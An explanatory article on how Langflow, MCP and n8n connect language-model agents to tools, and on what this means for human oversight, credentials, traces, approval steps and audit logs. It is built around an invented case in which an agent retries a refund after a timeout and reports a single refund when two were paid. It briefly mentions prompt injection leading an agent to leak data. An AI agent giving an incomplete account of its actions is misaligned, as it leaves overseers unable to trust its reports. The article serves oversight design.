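# Connecting language-model agents to Langflow and other workflow tools: what changes for human oversight

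## How a model is connected to a workflow tool

Workflow tools such as Langflow, n8n and Zapier run a series of steps that a person has laid out. For example, when a form arrives, the tool might copy its contents into a spreadsheet and notify a colleague. In many of these tools, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, now performs some of the steps. People also connect chat assistants to workflow tools so that the assistant can start a whole workflow on request.

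Human oversight of these systems means people can find out what the software did, stop it, and hold somebody responsible for the result. That is fairly easy when a person types a command and a single program carries it out. It gets harder when a chat message passes through one company's model, another company's workflow tool and a stranger's plug-in before an email goes out.

### A tool call, step by step

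A language model on its own only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the user gets a list of steps, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email, and has to carry them out by hand. With a tool call, a program carries them out instead.

The application first gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the function's inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a common standard for tool calls, gives the example of a function called get_weather. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model writes a short structured request containing the function's name and one argument, the location "New York". A request to delete a customer's records would have the same form. The application passes the weather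 request to the program behind the function, which looks up the weather and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy". The application adds that text to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes an answer.

In this sequence, the model requests actions but never executes them itself. A program handles each request and can pause for an approval step, in which a person accepts or rejects what the model proposes. The model learns the outcome only from the program's report. If the program reports that an email was sent when it wasn't, the model will normally continue as if it had been.

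The specification recommends that applications also return errors to the model, such as a wrongly formatted date, so that it can adjust its request and try again. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore not know about earlier failed attempts.

When software repeats this cycle until a task is finished, with the model choosing each next call, the whole arrangement is an agent.

### Fixed steps and chosen steps

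Programmers often run the cycle with an agent framework, a code library that also passes on the tool calls and keeps track of the task's progress. Examples include LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK. Workflow tools offer much the same to people who would rather draw a diagram than write code. In Langflow, the saved diagram is called a flow, and the documentation defines each component in it as a single step.

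A company could automate the handling of its incoming invoices in two ways. One is to draw the steps in a diagram. A model extracts the amount from each invoice, and a branch sends invoices over 1,000 dollars to a manager's folder and the rest to the accounting system. The model does not choose the next step, and anyone who reads the diagram can list every path an invoice might take. The other way is to give an agent three tools (read mail, write to the ledger, send messages) and tell it to deal with the invoices. Before the agent runs, a reviewer can see what it is able to do, but not which tools it will call, in what order or with what arguments.

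Most real flows fall between the two. In an example built with Langflow in *Build Your Own GPT-5* (Kumar, 2025), one agent labels each question by whether it needs long thought, an ordinary if-else branch routes the question by that label, and specialised agents produce the answer. Langflow's founders intended this mixture from the start. Co-founder Rodrigo Nader wrote in *Langflow + DataStax* (2024) that they had bet on putting rule-based logic on top of agent decisions because they wanted control and safety. Still, a flow diagram can look more fixed than it is, because one box on the canvas may stand for a long run of choices. According to the Langflow documentation on agents, a builder can attach any component to an agent as a tool, including another agent.

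Workflow tools also keep information between runs. Langflow added long-term memory for flows in June 2026 (Langflow, 2026), so material from an earlier conversation can affect a later one. A flow can also start with nobody present. The Langflow documentation describes starting flows through a request from other software or through a webhook, a message that one web service sends another when something happens. n8n and Zapier can also run workflows on a schedule. Unattended starts may matter more for oversight than memory does, since a confirmation prompt is of little use if the flow has no way of reaching someone who can respond.

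### Delegated credentials

Software needs permission from a service to read a mailbox or post in Slack. A delegated credential is a key or token that lets software act on that service with a person's or an organisation's authority. The simplest kind is an API key, a long secret string that the person copies from one service into another.

The other common kind comes from a sign-in procedure called OAuth, which Langdock, a company with a platform for AI assistants, explains in its help pages. The platform sends the user to the login page of a service such as Google, where the user signs in and agrees to specific kinds of access. The service then issues a token, which the platform stores and refreshes automatically. The agent can now reach whatever the user can, within the access granted, without the user having to sign in again. Langflow has worked in a similar way since version 1.13, released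 in October 2026. Its release notes list Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Slack accounts among the "persistent connections" it can store.

The person who grants access may not be the person who uses it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorises a connector (a plug-in, often from a third party, that lets an agent act in another service) once, and employees inherit access at their first login. This is convenient, and central control has security advantages, but an employee may trigger actions under a permission they never read. The connected service receives a valid token, but whether its records also show that a model composed the request depends on the service.

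### The Model Context Protocol

Until late 2024, developers who wanted to connect a model to a new service usually had to write code for that particular pair. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced a common standard to address this. With the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, the maker of a service writes one program, called a server, that offers tools in a standard format, and any application that follows the standard can use them. The project compares MCP to a USB-C port, and its introductory page lists Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the applications that support it. The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025, according to Frontegg's *What is MCP (Model Context Protocol)?*. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main code libraries close to half a billion times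 a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The application that the person uses, such as Claude or Cursor, is the client. (Strictly, the specification calls the application the host, and a client is a component inside it that talks to one server.) The client requests each server's list of tools and, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, merges the lists into a single registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the right server and brings back the result. Some servers run on the user's own computer. Others run on a company's machines and serve many clients at once. The arguments of every call to these remote servers leave the user's computer.

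The Model Context Protocol specification recommends human control over tool calls but does not require it. It states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and that applications should display the inputs before sending them. In technical standards of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, and "must" marks an obligation. The obligations here fall mostly on servers, which must validate inputs and control access. The specification explicitly leaves the form of user interaction to each application, so a client can conform to it whether it requests approval before every deletion or never does.

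The version of 28 July 2026 did standardise another way to ask the user. A server can now answer a call by requesting more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said this would let its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. This is useful partly because the company that runs the database knows better than a general-purpose chat application which queries are destructive. It works only if the server's developer has programmed it to ask and the client can show the question to a person.

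### Langflow and the three ways of connecting

Langflow is an open-source visual builder for flows and agents, now maintained by IBM. Logspace, a Brazilian-founded company, released it in 2023 as a user interface for LangChain, a popular code library. In April 2024 DataStax, a database company, announced an agreement to buy Logspace. In February 2025 IBM announced that it planned to buy DataStax (Nader, 2025, *Big news for Langflow!*). *IBM Officially Closes Deal, Acquiring DataStax* (I-Connect007) reported the closing that May. A later IBM notice (2025) gives the completion date as 1 November 2025, when sales of DataStax products moved to IBM contracts.

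DataStax hosted Langflow for its customers until 9 April 2026, according to its *Astra DB Serverless release notes*, which direct users to the open-source version. An organisation that runs the open-source version itself also holds the stored credentials and whatever records exist. It also decides whether to switch on the oversight features added in 2026, which are approval steps (July) and an audit log of who did or changed what, and when (October).

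A model and Langflow can meet in three ways.

In the simplest setup, Langflow calls a model. A step in the flow sends text to a model provider such as OpenAI or Google, usually with an API key that the flow's builder has stored, and the reply goes to the next step. If the model only summarises a document, little can go wrong beyond a bad summary, although the provider does receive the text.

Langflow can also call outside connectors. The builder adds a component that connects to an MCP server and attaches it to an agent in the flow. According to the Langflow documentation, the builder can select one tool from the server, but the field is blank by default, which gives access to all of them. The builder can store the server's token under a name, and Langflow inserts the real value just before each request. Because Langflow is the MCP client here, the recommendation about confirmation prompts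 applies to Langflow and to whoever built the flow. If a webhook started the run, there may be no person at a screen to see a prompt.

The third way reverses the direction, so that a chat or coding application calls a flow as one of its tools. The Langflow documentation describes this setup for Cursor and Claude, with an API key that belongs to the project's owner.

These connections can also be chained, so that more than one model makes choices between a person's request and the result. For example, an employee asks Claude for something, Claude calls a flow, an agent inside the flow uses a different provider's model to choose a connector, and the connector sends an email.

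### The parties and the three questions

Chains of this kind typically involve six parties, though one company or person can fill several roles. For example, Anthropic makes both the Claude application and the model inside it, and a programmer who installs Langflow at home is both user and deployer.

| Party | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request | An employee typing into Claude |
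| Client maker | The application, including what it displays and when it asks for confirmation | Anthropic |
| Model provider | The model that writes the tool calls | OpenAI |
| Workflow tool maker | The software that executes the flow, and its default settings | IBM, for Langflow |
| Connector maker | The plug-in that acts in another service | A company or volunteer publishing an MCP server |
| Deployer | The decision to use the agent, and its tools and permissions | The employer |

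Each party can see its own part of what was done. The client can show the user which tool the model called and what the tool returned, but the steps inside a flow run on the Langflow server, where the user may not have an account. The operator of a remote connector can record the calls that reach it, but not the conversation that led to them unless someone passes it along.

A person can stop an agent's action at several points. The client can ask for approval before a call, the flow can pause partway through, and a connector's server can request confirmation. Whoever controls the credential can also revoke it, which prevents further actions but does not recall an email that has already been sent. The Model Context Protocol architecture assigns consent and authorisation to the host application. That is sensible when a person is using the host, but approving one call from Claude to a flow does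 not mean approving everything the flow then does.

The technology does not settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. A token shows whose authority the software acted under, but that person may be an administrator who did not know about the task. Langflow's MIT licence lets anyone use the software free of charge and disclaims liability for it. IBM's *Langflow* product page offers paid support to organisations. Neither the licence nor paid support determines what the deployer, or anyone else involved, owes a customer whose records an agent has wrongly deleted.

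## A Langflow flow offered as a single tool: who sees what

To a chat assistant, a Langflow flow is a single tool, however many steps it contains. Langflow sets up an MCP server for each project (a folder of flows) and offers each flow in the project that contains a Chat Output component as a tool on that server. By default, this happens as soon as somebody creates the project. The author can untick flows that outside applications should not be able to call, and an administrator can turn off the automatic registration.

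The connecting application gets only a short definition of each tool, and Model Context Protocol definitions have no field for the steps inside. The flow's author types the tool's name and description in a settings dialog. If the author skips this, the tool's name is the flow's ID, a string such as adbbf8c7-0a34-493b-90ea-5e8b42f78b66, and neither a model nor a person reading a permission prompt can tell from it what the tool does.

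The model chooses tools by these names and descriptions. Langflow's own example is a flow that answers questions about a résumé, with the description "A flow for analyzing Emily's resume." The model in Cursor can pick that tool if the user asks about Emily's job experience, and can infer that it doesn't apply if the user asks about Alex's. But the model can judge only by the label, so if the flow's author had loaded Alex's résumé by mistake, the model would still have called the flow for questions about Emily.

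Langflow advises authors to describe a flow's actions completely and accurately, but it is up to them to keep the description accurate. If a developer adds a refund step to a flow that used to check delivery dates and forgets to edit the description, the client will keep showing the old description.

### An invented example: settling an order

The rest of this section follows one refund. The shop, the people and the order are invented, but the flow uses features that Langflow documents.

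A lamp shop's developer has built a flow named settle_order, with the description "Settles a problem with a customer's order." The flow contains an agent with three tools. One looks up orders in the shop's database, one issues refunds through an MCP server that a payments company runs, and one sends email from the shop's connected Google Workspace account.

A customer complains that an 80-dollar lamp arrived broken. A clerk pastes the complaint into a chat assistant and asks it to settle order 4182. The assistant's model picks settle_order, the client asks for permission to run it, and the clerk accepts. (In the May 2025 edition of its guide, Langflow shows the equivalent moment in Cursor, where the user clicks a single "Run tool" button.) The agent in the flow then makes five tool calls:

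1. It looks up the order and finds the lamp at 80 dollars.
2. It requests a refund of 80 dollars. The payments company's server doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the limit the developer has set, so Langflow reports a timeout to the agent.
3. It requests the same refund again, and this time gets a confirmation.
4. It looks up the order again to check that the status has changed.
5. It emails the customer about the refund.

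The clerk reads, "Refunded 80 dollars on order 4182 and emailed the customer." But the payments company had also carried out the first request, though slowly, and the customer received 160 dollars.

A timeout means no answer arrived in time, and the action may or may not have happened. Langflow waits 180 seconds by default for a call to an MCP server, and builders can change the limit for each component. A longer limit would have made this error less likely. It would also have kept the clerk waiting on a tool that appeared to be running, because Langflow's MCP servers don't send progress notifications unless the operator turns them on.

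### What reaches each party

The table covers a setup that runs Langflow 1.13, released on 22 October 2026, with its default settings. In this setup, the assistant and the flow use models from different providers, and the payments company runs the refund server on its own machines.

| Party | What reaches it by default | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The permission prompt and the flow's final answer | The five inner calls, including the timeout |
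| Client | The clerk's conversation, the tool's definition, the request it sends and the final answer | The five inner calls |
| Provider of the assistant's model | The conversation, the tool's definition and the final answer | The five inner calls |
| Provider of the flow's model | The agent's instructions, the request, and the inner calls with their results | The rest of the clerk's conversation |
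| Langflow operator | Each step of the flow, with inputs, outputs, times and errors | The clerk's identity and the rest of the conversation |
| Connector maker (the payments company) | Two refund requests, with their arguments and the token that authorised them | The clerk's conversation, the order lookups and the email |

Langflow has to send the task and the results so far to the provider of the flow's model before each new call. The shop's developer chose that provider, and the clerk may not know its name. If one company supplies both models, it receives the data sent to each, though in separate requests and probably under separate accounts.

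What the payments company sees depends partly on the agent. If the refund tool has a free-text field for the reason, the agent may well copy the customer's complaint into it.

No single row shows the whole error. The Langflow operator can find a timeout followed by a second request, which is suspicious. Only the payments company has a record that both refunds went through, but they could be two legitimate refunds on one order. Somebody has to put the two records together. The clerk is best placed to know that the customer had bought one lamp, but has neither record.

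### The project owner's key

To connect a client, someone copies a block of settings from Langflow into the client's configuration file or has Langflow write it there. The block includes an API key belonging to the project's owner. New projects have required a key by default since version 1.13.2, which is much safer than the None setting, which lets anyone who can reach the server run its flows.

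The drawback is that it is hard to tell who made a call. In the example the project's owner is the developer, so if five clerks have the same block in their configuration files, all five reach Langflow as the developer. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, the server stores each key's total number of uses and the time of the last one. The sample trace in Langflow's *Monitor endpoints* has the flow's ID, a session ID, the start time, the input and the output, but no field for the caller. In sample chat messages, the sender's name is "User". A manager who wants to know which clerk settled order 4182 would have to compare the time in the trace with the clerks' chat histories.

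The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol doesn't fix this. It recommends that clients identify themselves on every request, but "client" here means the software, so the operator might learn that a request came from Cursor rather than Claude.

As a partial remedy, the developer can create a separate named key for each clerk. The use counts then show which clerks use the tool, but Langflow keeps only the time of each key's latest use, and the sample traces don't link a run to a key. Giving the clerks their own Langflow accounts doesn't help by itself, because the configuration requires a key belonging to the project's owner. Each clerk could own a copy of the project, but the shop would then have to keep five refund flows up to date. Langflow also supports OAuth for MCP, so that people first sign in through a service such as GitHub. The shop could then shut out one clerk without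 changing everyone's key, and the sign-in service may keep useful records.

Even so, Langflow's *Authorization* describes access through a project's MCP server as "owner-scoped", which is an exception. When a signed-in user runs a flow that a colleague has shared inside Langflow, the run belongs to that user and uses their files and stored credentials, never the owner's. Langflow therefore already has a design that would attribute a refund to a clerk, but the current release doesn't apply it to MCP.

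The key also gives a clerk more access than they need. It has all the privileges of the user who created it, so the key in a clerk's configuration file can run the developer's other flows. On a single-user installation it has full administrator rights. The key also works for Langflow's monitoring interface, so a clerk with some technical skill could use it to read the trace of the five inner calls, which the chat window doesn't show, and to edit or delete stored chat messages. Langflow marks edited messages as edited. Stored messages are therefore weak evidence in a dispute about what a clerk asked for, although the traces may still hold a copy of the text.

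If a flow calls another MCP server, Langflow can also forward the key or token from the incoming request to that server, but only if the builder adds a header for it. This is useful when the second server also belongs to the shop, or when the token identifies the individual clerk. But if the developer configured it for the refund server, the payments company would receive a key with the developer's Langflow privileges.

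Deleting the key in Langflow immediately stops the refund tool for every clerk who shares that key. Deleting Langflow's stored copy of the token for the payments company doesn't cancel the token, so if the token has leaked, the shop has to revoke it with the payments company.

### What Langflow records and who can read it

The trace is the best record of the refund. Langflow's *Traces* explains that each run of a flow produces one trace, which is divided into spans. Each span covers one piece of work, such as a component, a tool call or a call to a model, and stores its start and end times, inputs, outputs and any error. Anyone who opened the trace for order 4182 would find the timeout and, just after it, a second request for the same 80 dollars.

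Langflow records traces by default and stores them in its own database. Users can read them on the Flow Activity page, download them as files or fetch them with an API key. The operator can turn tracing off with one setting. The trace documentation gives no retention period, so a shop that has to keep refund records or delete customers' data after a set time should set up its own procedure.

Langflow also keeps logs, but they are less useful here. A Logs pane in the visual editor lists the inputs and outputs of a flow's components. The server's application log is separate, and with default settings it contains only errors. Langflow's *Logs* gives a sample entry for an incoming request that includes both a user ID and a flow ID. The manager would want this entry, but a default installation would not write it because its level is "info". If the operator lowered the threshold, the user ID for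 a request with the shared key would presumably be the developer's. If the operator names a log file, Langflow starts a new one every day. Otherwise, the entries go to the server's standard output, and how long they last depends on what collects that output.

Reading the application log over the network requires another setting, which is off by default. When it is on, more people may have access to the log than the operator expects. The security company Tenable (2026) reported that two log endpoints checked that a caller had signed in but not that the caller had administrator rights, so any user of the server could read the entire buffer of recent entries. Tenable's advisory listed no known solution.

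Larger organisations often monitor all their software in one system. Langflow's *OpenTelemetry* describes an export to such systems with one entry per flow run, including the flow's ID, the outcome and how the request arrived. Our refund would appear as a run that arrived through "mcp" and ended "ok". Langflow deliberately leaves prompts, tool arguments and tool results out of this export. This keeps customers' addresses off an operations dashboard, which is surely right, but it also means that the people watching the dashboard would have no reason to check order 4182.

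#### Langfuse and LangSmith

Many developers send traces to a specialised service instead, or as well. Two common ones, Langfuse and LangSmith, show model calls and tool calls in more detail than ordinary monitoring software does. Once the operator has entered Langfuse credentials, Langflow automatically sends data about each run to Langfuse.

These connections apply to the whole server. Langflow warns that on a shared server, every user's inputs and outputs go to the same tracing project, and advises against a shared external tracer when users are untrusted. In the shop, a contractor with access to Langfuse for debugging a marketing flow could also read the refund emails. The tool's definition doesn't mention this copy, so neither the clerk nor the client is told that it exists.

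LangSmith's cloud service keeps traces for 400 days, then permanently deletes everything except limited metadata. A company that hosts its own copy of Langfuse controls the database and can decide how long to keep traces. Langfuse's *Audit Logs* describes an optional record of who has read the traces, available to customers with enterprise plans or licences. The record starts only when somebody turns it on, so turning it on now wouldn't show who read the refund emails last month. In Langfuse's cloud for US health data, the record is always on.

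### What the clerk consented to

Besides a chance to refuse each call, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users which tools the model can use and indicate when a tool runs. The previous version's introduction, from November 2025, had stronger wording. According to Model Context Protocol at that time, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. (The specification reserves formal force for "MUST" in capitals, so even this was closer to a principle than to a testable requirement.)

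The client in the example followed the current recommendations by showing the clerk a prompt and allowing the clerk to refuse. But the clerk could learn about the tool only from one sentence the developer had typed, "Settles a problem with a customer's order," which doesn't mention a refund, an amount or an email. A careful clerk might guess that the tool could issue a refund and send an email, but the prompt could not show the amount because the agent in the flow had not chosen it yet.

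Langflow is the client for the five inner calls, and the clerk would have seen more prompts only if the developer had built approval steps into the flow.

The payments company could also have intervened, using the new Model Context Protocol pattern that lets a server answer a call with a question. When it received the second request, the refund server could have asked whether the shop meant to refund the same amount twice. But the question would have gone to Langflow, and the clerk would have seen it only if Langflow passed it on. *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, a SecurityWeek article, describes the July version as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. In the shop's case, those responsibilities would fall to its own developer.

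### Hints about dangerous tools

An MCP server can mark some tools as riskier than others. A tool's definition can include four hints, which the specification calls annotations. They indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a server omits the hints, a client should assume by default that the tool can change things and may be destructive.

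Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) explain in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, that a client might use these hints, for example, to run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking and to request confirmation for a destructive one. Some products already use hints in a similar way. A diagram in Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) shows that a hint about outside access leads to a confirmation dialog in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI.

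The hints are weak protection because the server's author writes them. The specification therefore states that clients "MUST" treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Vaughan points out that a malicious server could label a destructive tool as read-only, and that Codex CLI's real protection is its sandbox, which restricts what programs can do on the user's computer whatever the label. This works well for a coding agent but doesn't help the clerk, because the Langflow server issues the refund and a sandbox on the clerk's computer can't stop it.

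Hints work poorly for flows even when everyone is honest. Langflow's instructions for offering flows cover the name and description but not how to set hints. A client that applies the cautious defaults will treat every flow as possibly destructive, even one that only looks up opening hours. This is the safe choice, but a clerk who gets the same prompt for opening hours and for refunds has little reason to read it closely.

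One set of hints also has to cover everything the flow might do. If any path through settle_order issues a refund, the flow is not read-only, even though the agent may only look up orders on many days. In the example, the hint about repeated calls matters most. If the payments company had marked its refund tool as unsafe to repeat, its server would have sent that hint to Langflow, the server's client. The hint would have prevented the second refund only if Langflow or the agent had acted on it.

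Combinations of tools are harder still. The blog post discusses the known danger that a hostile message can instruct an agent to leak private data if the agent can read that data, receives text from strangers and can send information out. A commenter quoted in the post proposes labels for these abilities, so that software could block any run that combines them. The refund flow has all three, since it reads order records, takes in customers' complaints and sends email. A client with direct access to the three tools could in principle detect the combination, but the clerk's client has only one tool, settle_order, and would need the developer to label it honestly with all three abilities.

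The March post counted five proposals for new hints, and an interest group at Model Context Protocol now lists six. The group is also considering hints that a server would attach to a tool's response. These could suit flows better than advance labels, since a server can describe a finished run more fully than one that has not started. With such a hint, settle_order could have reported to the client that it had moved money. The hint would arrive too late to prevent a refund, but the client could still show the clerk a warning.

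### The case for hiding the inner steps

There are still good reasons to offer a flow as one tool. If the clerk handled thirty orders a day and had to approve all five calls in each order, they would see 150 prompts, 60 of them for harmless lookups. Few people would read them all. The clerk is more likely to read one prompt per order, at least if it contains useful information.

With a flow, a developer can also set the sequence of steps once, test it on old complaints, and correct it in one place for all the clerks. A general chat assistant given the same three tools directly would have to work out the procedure again for each order, and might email the customer before the refund had gone through.

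Security also improves in some respects. The refund token and mailbox access stay on the Langflow server, so the clerk's application never holds them. The provider of the assistant's model receives the customer's order history only if the flow includes it in the answer. For a small shop, these advantages probably outweigh the loss of detail in the chat window, especially since the trace keeps that detail.

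The argument from testing is weaker for settle_order than it sounds, though, because an agent chooses the steps. The developer could have run the flow a hundred times without getting a slow response from the payments company, and so never learned that the agent would retry the refund. It would be safer to take the refund tool away from the agent and make the refund a fixed step that runs once, with a maximum amount. The agent could still read the complaint and write the email, where judgement is useful and mistakes do less harm.

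The permission prompt could also be more informative if the shop offered two flows, one that finds an order and one that refunds it. The assistant would look up the lamp first, then request permission to run the second flow with the text "refund 80 dollars on order 4182". In a client that displays the inputs, the clerk would see the amount before agreeing to it. This would add at most one prompt. The refund flow could also end with a fixed step that lists every attempt and its result, instead of a summary by the model. The clerk would then have read that the payments company had not answered in time, and could have checked with it before closing the order.

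## Langflow's approval steps and audit log

Langflow 1.11, released on 22 July, is the first version with a built-in way to make a flow wait for a person (Langflow, 2026). A developer can add an approval step in two ways.

The Human Input component sits at a fixed place on the canvas, and the flow pauses every time it reaches that place. The "Requires approval" setting applies to one of an agent's tools, and the run pauses only when the agent tries to call that tool. Langflow's *Human-in-the-Loop* illustrates the difference with an agent that writes Python code and can commit it to Git, a system for storing versions of code. If the builder places a Human Input component after the writing step, a person reads every draft and either lets the flow go on to the commit or sends the draft back for revision. If the builder requires approval for the commit tool instead, the agent can write and rewrite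 the code without asking anyone until it tries to commit it.

Human Input also splits the flow into a branch for each decision the reviewer can make, and the builder chooses what happens on each branch. Langflow's *Human Input* lists Approve and Reject as the defaults and gives Escalate as an example of a third option. Tool approval adds no branches, so after a rejection the agent presumably decides what to do next. It might explain the refusal or try a smaller refund.

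### From pause to resumption

When a run pauses, Langflow saves its state as a checkpoint, from which the run will later continue. The reviewer reads the text the builder entered, such as an instruction to review a summary before it goes to a customer, and picks an action. The choices appear in an approval pane in the Playground, the test chat in Langflow's editor. Other software can also send the decision through Langflow's API, so a company could build its own approval page.

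Langflow then continues from the checkpoint without running the completed steps again. This is important when a step moves money. Suppose settle_order issues the refund and then pauses so somebody can check the email. If Langflow restarted from the beginning after the approval, the customer would get a second refund.

However, a checkpoint can become outdated. If the agent looks up order 4182 on Friday and the manager approves the refund on Monday, Langflow won't repeat the lookup, so it will miss any refund a colleague made for the lamp by phone on Saturday. The developer can guard against this by adding a fresh lookup to the Approve branch, just before the refund. A checkpoint also can't correct a mistaken record, such as the timeout that Langflow recorded for the first lamp refund.

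With Human Input, the builder can also decide what happens if nobody answers. The "Enable Fallback" setting adds a time limit and a fallback output. When the time runs out, the flow continues on the fallback branch. The documentation doesn't specify a limit on how long a flow without this setting will wait. For a refund, a sensible fallback is to alert another manager or end the run with a message that no money has moved. But the builder can connect the fallback branch to any step, including the refund itself, which would then be issued without anyone approving it.

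### What approval would have caught in the lamp refund

The Human Input component doesn't fit settle_order as the developer built it, because the agent is a single box on the canvas and issues the refund inside that box. The developer could place the component only before the agent, when nobody knows the amount yet, or after it, when the agent has already issued the refund.

The developer would first have to split the flow. An agent would read the complaint, look up the order and propose a refund. A Human Input component would show the proposal to a manager, and the Approve branch would lead to a fixed step that issues the refund once.

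The developer can add tool approval without rebuilding anything, by turning on "Requires approval" for the refund tool. On order 4182, the run would have paused at the first request for 80 dollars and again at the second request, after the timeout. The second pause would have given the manager a chance to prevent the double refund. But a manager who has just approved 80 dollars for the order and sees the same request again may well assume that the first click didn't register.

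| Error | Human Input before a fixed refund step | Approval on the agent's refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to refund 800 dollars instead of 80 | Caught, if the text shows the amount and the manager reads it | Caught, on the same conditions |
| The agent repeats a refund after a timeout | Doesn't arise, because the step runs once | Pauses again, but the manager has to recognise the repeat |
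| A colleague refunds the order while the request waits | Missed without a fresh lookup | Missed, unless the manager checks |
| The agent wrongly decides against a refund | Caught, if the manager reviews every proposal | Missed, because the agent never calls the tool |
| The email promises a refund that failed | Missed without a second approval step | Missed, unless the email tool also requires approval |

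The split flow prevents the double refund because nothing retries the fixed step, and the manager's approval contributes little to this. If the payments company responded slowly, someone would still have to check whether the refund had gone through.

Reviewing every proposal, including those that recommend no refund, also takes time. The developer could put an if-else branch before the Human Input component so that only refunds over, for example, 50 dollars go to the manager. Some errors would then be missed again, because nobody would see the cases where the agent wrongly refused a refund. For this shop, I still expect the split flow to be worth the work, with tool approval as a reasonable stopgap.

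### When another application calls the flow

The clerk works in a chat assistant and never opens the Playground. Neither Langflow's pages on approval steps nor its page on serving flows over MCP describes what happens when a flow called over MCP reaches an approval step. The shop would have to test whether the assistant waits, gets an error or gets a message that the refund is pending.

If Langflow turned each pause into a question from its MCP server, the clerk would see it in the chat window, but the documentation doesn't describe this either. The clerk would also be the one asked to decide, which wouldn't help a shop that wants a manager to approve refunds.

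Human Input has settings for the text, the actions, the time limit and the fallback, but none for who may answer. The clerk's configuration file contains the developer's API key. If Langflow accepts that key for sending decisions, as it does for most API requests, a technically skilled clerk could approve their own refund. Roles would usually prevent this, but Langflow needs a plugin to enforce them. Without the plugin, the role check lets any signed-in user take any action.

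A tool call can also time out while it waits for approval. The default limit is 180 seconds when Langflow makes the call, for example when a second flow uses settle_order as a tool. When Claude or Cursor makes the call, the limit depends on that application. Suppose the second flow calls settle_order while the manager is at lunch, and the call stays open during the pause. After three minutes the second flow gets a timeout, and its agent may call settle_order again. The manager then comes back to two requests for the same refund, and approving both would repeat the original error.

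The operator can raise the limit for the whole server, but few callers can sensibly wait for hours. It might be better to give Human Input a shorter limit than the caller's, such as 120 seconds, with a fallback branch that returns "Nobody has approved this yet, and no refund has been issued." This works only if the call stays open during the pause, so it also needs testing.

For longer waits, a program can start the flow in the background. According to Langflow's *Workflow API (Beta)*, the program immediately gets a job ID that it can use to check on the run later or stop it. The clerk's assistant uses MCP, though, so the shop would have to write software to connect it to the API.

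n8n's approval feature deals more directly with the question of who answers. Since version 2.6, a builder can put a human review step between an agent and any of its tools, and n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* lists nine channels for the request, including Slack, Gmail and Microsoft Teams. The clerk could chat with the agent in one window while a particular manager receives the refund request in Slack. The builder can include the tool's name and the arguments the model has chosen, and if the manager refuses, n8n cancels the call and informs the agent. The arguments may not be enough to judge by. In a comment on n8n's *New human-in-the-loop capabilities add fine-grained control*, a user noted that a request to delete an email contains only the email's ID, while the reviewer needs the subject and sender. Another user recommended fetching those details with an ordinary step before the approval,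 so that they don't depend on the model. Whether a refusal reliably prevents the action is a separate matter, in n8n as in any other software.

### Rules in place of a reviewer

Some checks don't need a person each time. Langflow (2026) introduced the Policies component, which is still in beta, with version 1.9 on 13 April. The builder writes business rules in ordinary language, and a model turns them into code. Langflow runs that code before each call to a guarded tool and blocks any call that breaks a rule, whatever the agent's reasoning.

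A May walk-through by Langflow (2026) uses the example of a clinic that gives a 10% discount only to Gold members. The builder connects the booking tools to the Policies component, then connects the guarded versions of those tools to the agent. In "Generate" mode, the component writes the code and shows it to the builder to read and correct. The builder then switches to "Guard" mode, which reuses the approved code. The walk-through advises against vague rules such as "validate properly" and recommends rules that code can check from the call's arguments or from data it can look up.

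The software behind the component, ToolGuard, comes from IBM Research. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated airline customer service in the τ-bench benchmark and reported encouraging but preliminary results. The finished code is more predictable than a model following written instructions. But the model that writes the code can still misread a rule, and ToolGuard's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools* states that a human needs to review the results, which would be hard for a shop without a programmer.

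In the lamp refund case, the rule "Never refund more than the price of the order" would stop a refund of 800 dollars but allow both requests for 80 dollars, because each is within the limit. "Never refund an order that already has a refund" is a better rule if the code can look up earlier refunds. Even then, the payments company might not yet have listed the first refund when the agent tried again. To cover that case, the shop would need to record unanswered requests and have the rule count them too.

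The component is also easy to switch off. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, disabling it passes on the original, unguarded tools, so the flow keeps working without the checks. In versions up to 1.9.2, a security flaw also let a signed-in user hide malicious Python code in the component's guard fields, and the server would run it even if the operator had blocked custom code. IBM reports that a fix extended the validation to every field that contains code.

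Administrators can set broader limits for a whole server. Langflow's *Catalog and model policy* (version 1.13 documentation) explains how they can block a component, a model or a single action in a connected service, such as deleting files in Google Drive. A flow that still contains a blocked component won't run. Nothing is blocked until an administrator writes such a policy. A shop could use these policies to forbid an action, but not to cap a refund at the price of a lamp.

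### What the audit log records

Langflow 1.13 added an audit log, which is off until the operator sets LANGFLOW_AUDIT_ENABLED to true. Langflow then keeps an append-only history of operations on flows and projects, adding new entries without changing old ones. According to Langflow's release notes, each entry records who attempted a change, to which flow or project, when, how the attempt ended and what the change wrote. Operators read the entries through the API.

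If somebody turned off "Requires approval" for the refund tool on a Tuesday, the traces from Wednesday onwards would show refunds without pauses, but not who had changed the setting. The audit log should show who did, as long as the operator had turned the log on before Tuesday.

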